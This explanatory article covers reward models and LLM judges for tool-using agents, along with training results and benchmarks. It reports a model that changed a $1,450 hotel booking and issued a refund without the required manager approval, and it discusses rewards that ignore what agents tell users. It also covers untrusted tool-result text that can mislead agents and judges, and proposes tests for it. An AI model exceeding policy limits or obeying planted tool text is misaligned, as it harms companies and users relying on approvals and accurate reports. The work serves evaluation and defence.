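These figures measure how often agents fail, not how often judges miss the failures. To measure that, researchers could give a reward model the transcripts of the same runs, ask whether each task succeeded, and compare its answers with the database checks. The share of failed runs that it approved would show how much accuracy a judge loses by reading only text. In the OpenComputer study, a program agreed with human reviewers more often than an LLM judge did, which suggests that the loss can be substantial.

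### Training on the final records

The database check can also serve as the reward in training, without a learned reward model. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B for 50 steps with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a passing run and 0 for a failing one. According to PyTorchKR, the team used 187 training tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed before this training, which suits GRPO.

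| Result on the 507 test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| successful runs, out of 10,140 | 5,242 (51.7%) | 6,163 (60.8%) |
| tasks passed all 20 times | 38 | 107 |
| tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The rise in average success is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop of seven tasks in the last row is too small to interpret with confidence. Microsoft's team sees the overall pattern as "sharpening", meaning that the model more often repeats approaches that already worked but learns to solve few new tasks.

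In one test task from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. Before training, the model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, issued a refund and told the traveller that the change had been made. This was true, but the change broke company policy. After training, the model left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts, and in 19 of them all the other records were also correct.

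The model might have become better at following policies in general, or it might have become less willing to make changes. An overly cautious model would fail tasks that require a change, so the higher overall success rate suggests that this wasn't a major problem. The rate rose in all five areas, with gains ranging from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in banking.

The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, trained with LoRA, improved less evenly. Its overall score rose from 5.7% to 13.3%, with a gain of 22 points in retail but only about one point in each of the two internal support areas. Even with a reliable reward, a model learns little from tasks on which it almost never succeeds.

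It isn't clear how far these gains extend to unfamiliar work. Microsoft said in its post that the test covered different areas from the training tasks, but PyTorchKR found that the project's own documentation described new tasks in the same areas and explicitly disclaimed anything broader. The 187 training tasks aren't public, so outsiders can't compare them with the test to find out.

The training reward misses the same failures as the benchmark. If a task checks only the database, a run with the right records gets full reward regardless of what the agent tells the user. Training could therefore make an agent's database changes more reliable without making what it tells users more accurate, and the test would detect this only on the 30 tasks that check the reply.

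For many tasks, a company has no expected database to compare with, but it can still record what changed. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks, compares complete snapshots of the environment from before and after a run to find unintended changes, such as the deletion of an unrelated file. A developer could produce the list of changes without a reference answer and give it to an LLM judge along with the transcript. The judge would still have to decide whether each change was right, but it wouldn't have to rely on the agent's account of what had changed.

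### Unauthorised and irreversible calls

A check on the final records comes too late to stop a mistaken email or payment, so a reward model has to reject the call before it runs. FC-RewardBench, TRBench-BFCL and ToolPRMBench all test judgements of proposed calls, but none has a category for policy breaches. AgentProcessBench has a rule for them, but its judges review finished runs.

The τ²-bench runs in AgentProcessBench provide the closest measured rates. Agents in these runs must follow a company's policy, and Fan and colleagues found that the first error often came late and breached that policy. The best judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 with reasoning, correctly located the first error in 65.6% of the runs. This figure includes other kinds of error and error-free runs, so the detection rate for policy breaches alone could be higher or lower.

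The instructions to the judges are also ambiguous on this point. One rule assigns −1 to any breach of the policy, while another assigns +1 if the assistant carries out a user's specific instruction, even if that departs from the overall goal. In the hotel example, the traveller explicitly asked for a change that the policy didn't yet allow. The prompt doesn't rank these rules, so two careful judges could give opposite labels.

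AgentProcessBench gives the same score, −1, to a misread search result and to the deletion of an essential file. Fan and colleagues cite irreversible harm as a reason for building the benchmark, but their scores don't separate it from errors that an agent can easily undo. If a set of runs contains nine misread search results and one deletion, a judge that finds only the misreadings detects 90% of the errors. If the deletion does 50 times as much harm as a misreading, those nine errors account for 9/59 of the total harm, or about 15%.

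A more direct test would pair two well-formed calls that both appear to help the user, one of which requires an approval the agent doesn't have. The reward model would need the policy and any record of approval in its input. ThinkingBox's policies run from 945 to 3,684 words, short enough to include in full. The copying example in ToolPRMBench, where the wrong call directly does what the user asked, suggests such pairs could be hard for judges.

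### Text inside tool results

Tool results often contain text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, such as a web page or a customer's email. That text could include a claim that a task is complete or an instruction to the reader. Li, Ko and colleagues cite AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether untrusted tool results mislead agents. A reward model that reads the same results could also be misled, but an agent's score on AgentDojo doesn't measure whether the reward model is.

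IBM's ToolRM is less exposed to misleading text in tool results because it doesn't receive the results of the calls it scores. Judges in ToolPRMBench and AgentProcessBench receive results from earlier steps. AgentProcessBench instructs its judges to treat tool messages only as evidence, while ToolPRMBench's standard prompt has no such instruction. Neither benchmark deliberately plants misleading text, so their scores don't show whether the instruction works.

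Researchers could measure the effect by giving a judge two versions of the same run, one with an ordinary tool result and one with the same result plus a sentence that supports the wrong verdict. The agent's actions and the correct labels would be identical, so any consistent change in the judge's verdicts would come from the added text. A third version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how much of the change came from the extra length.
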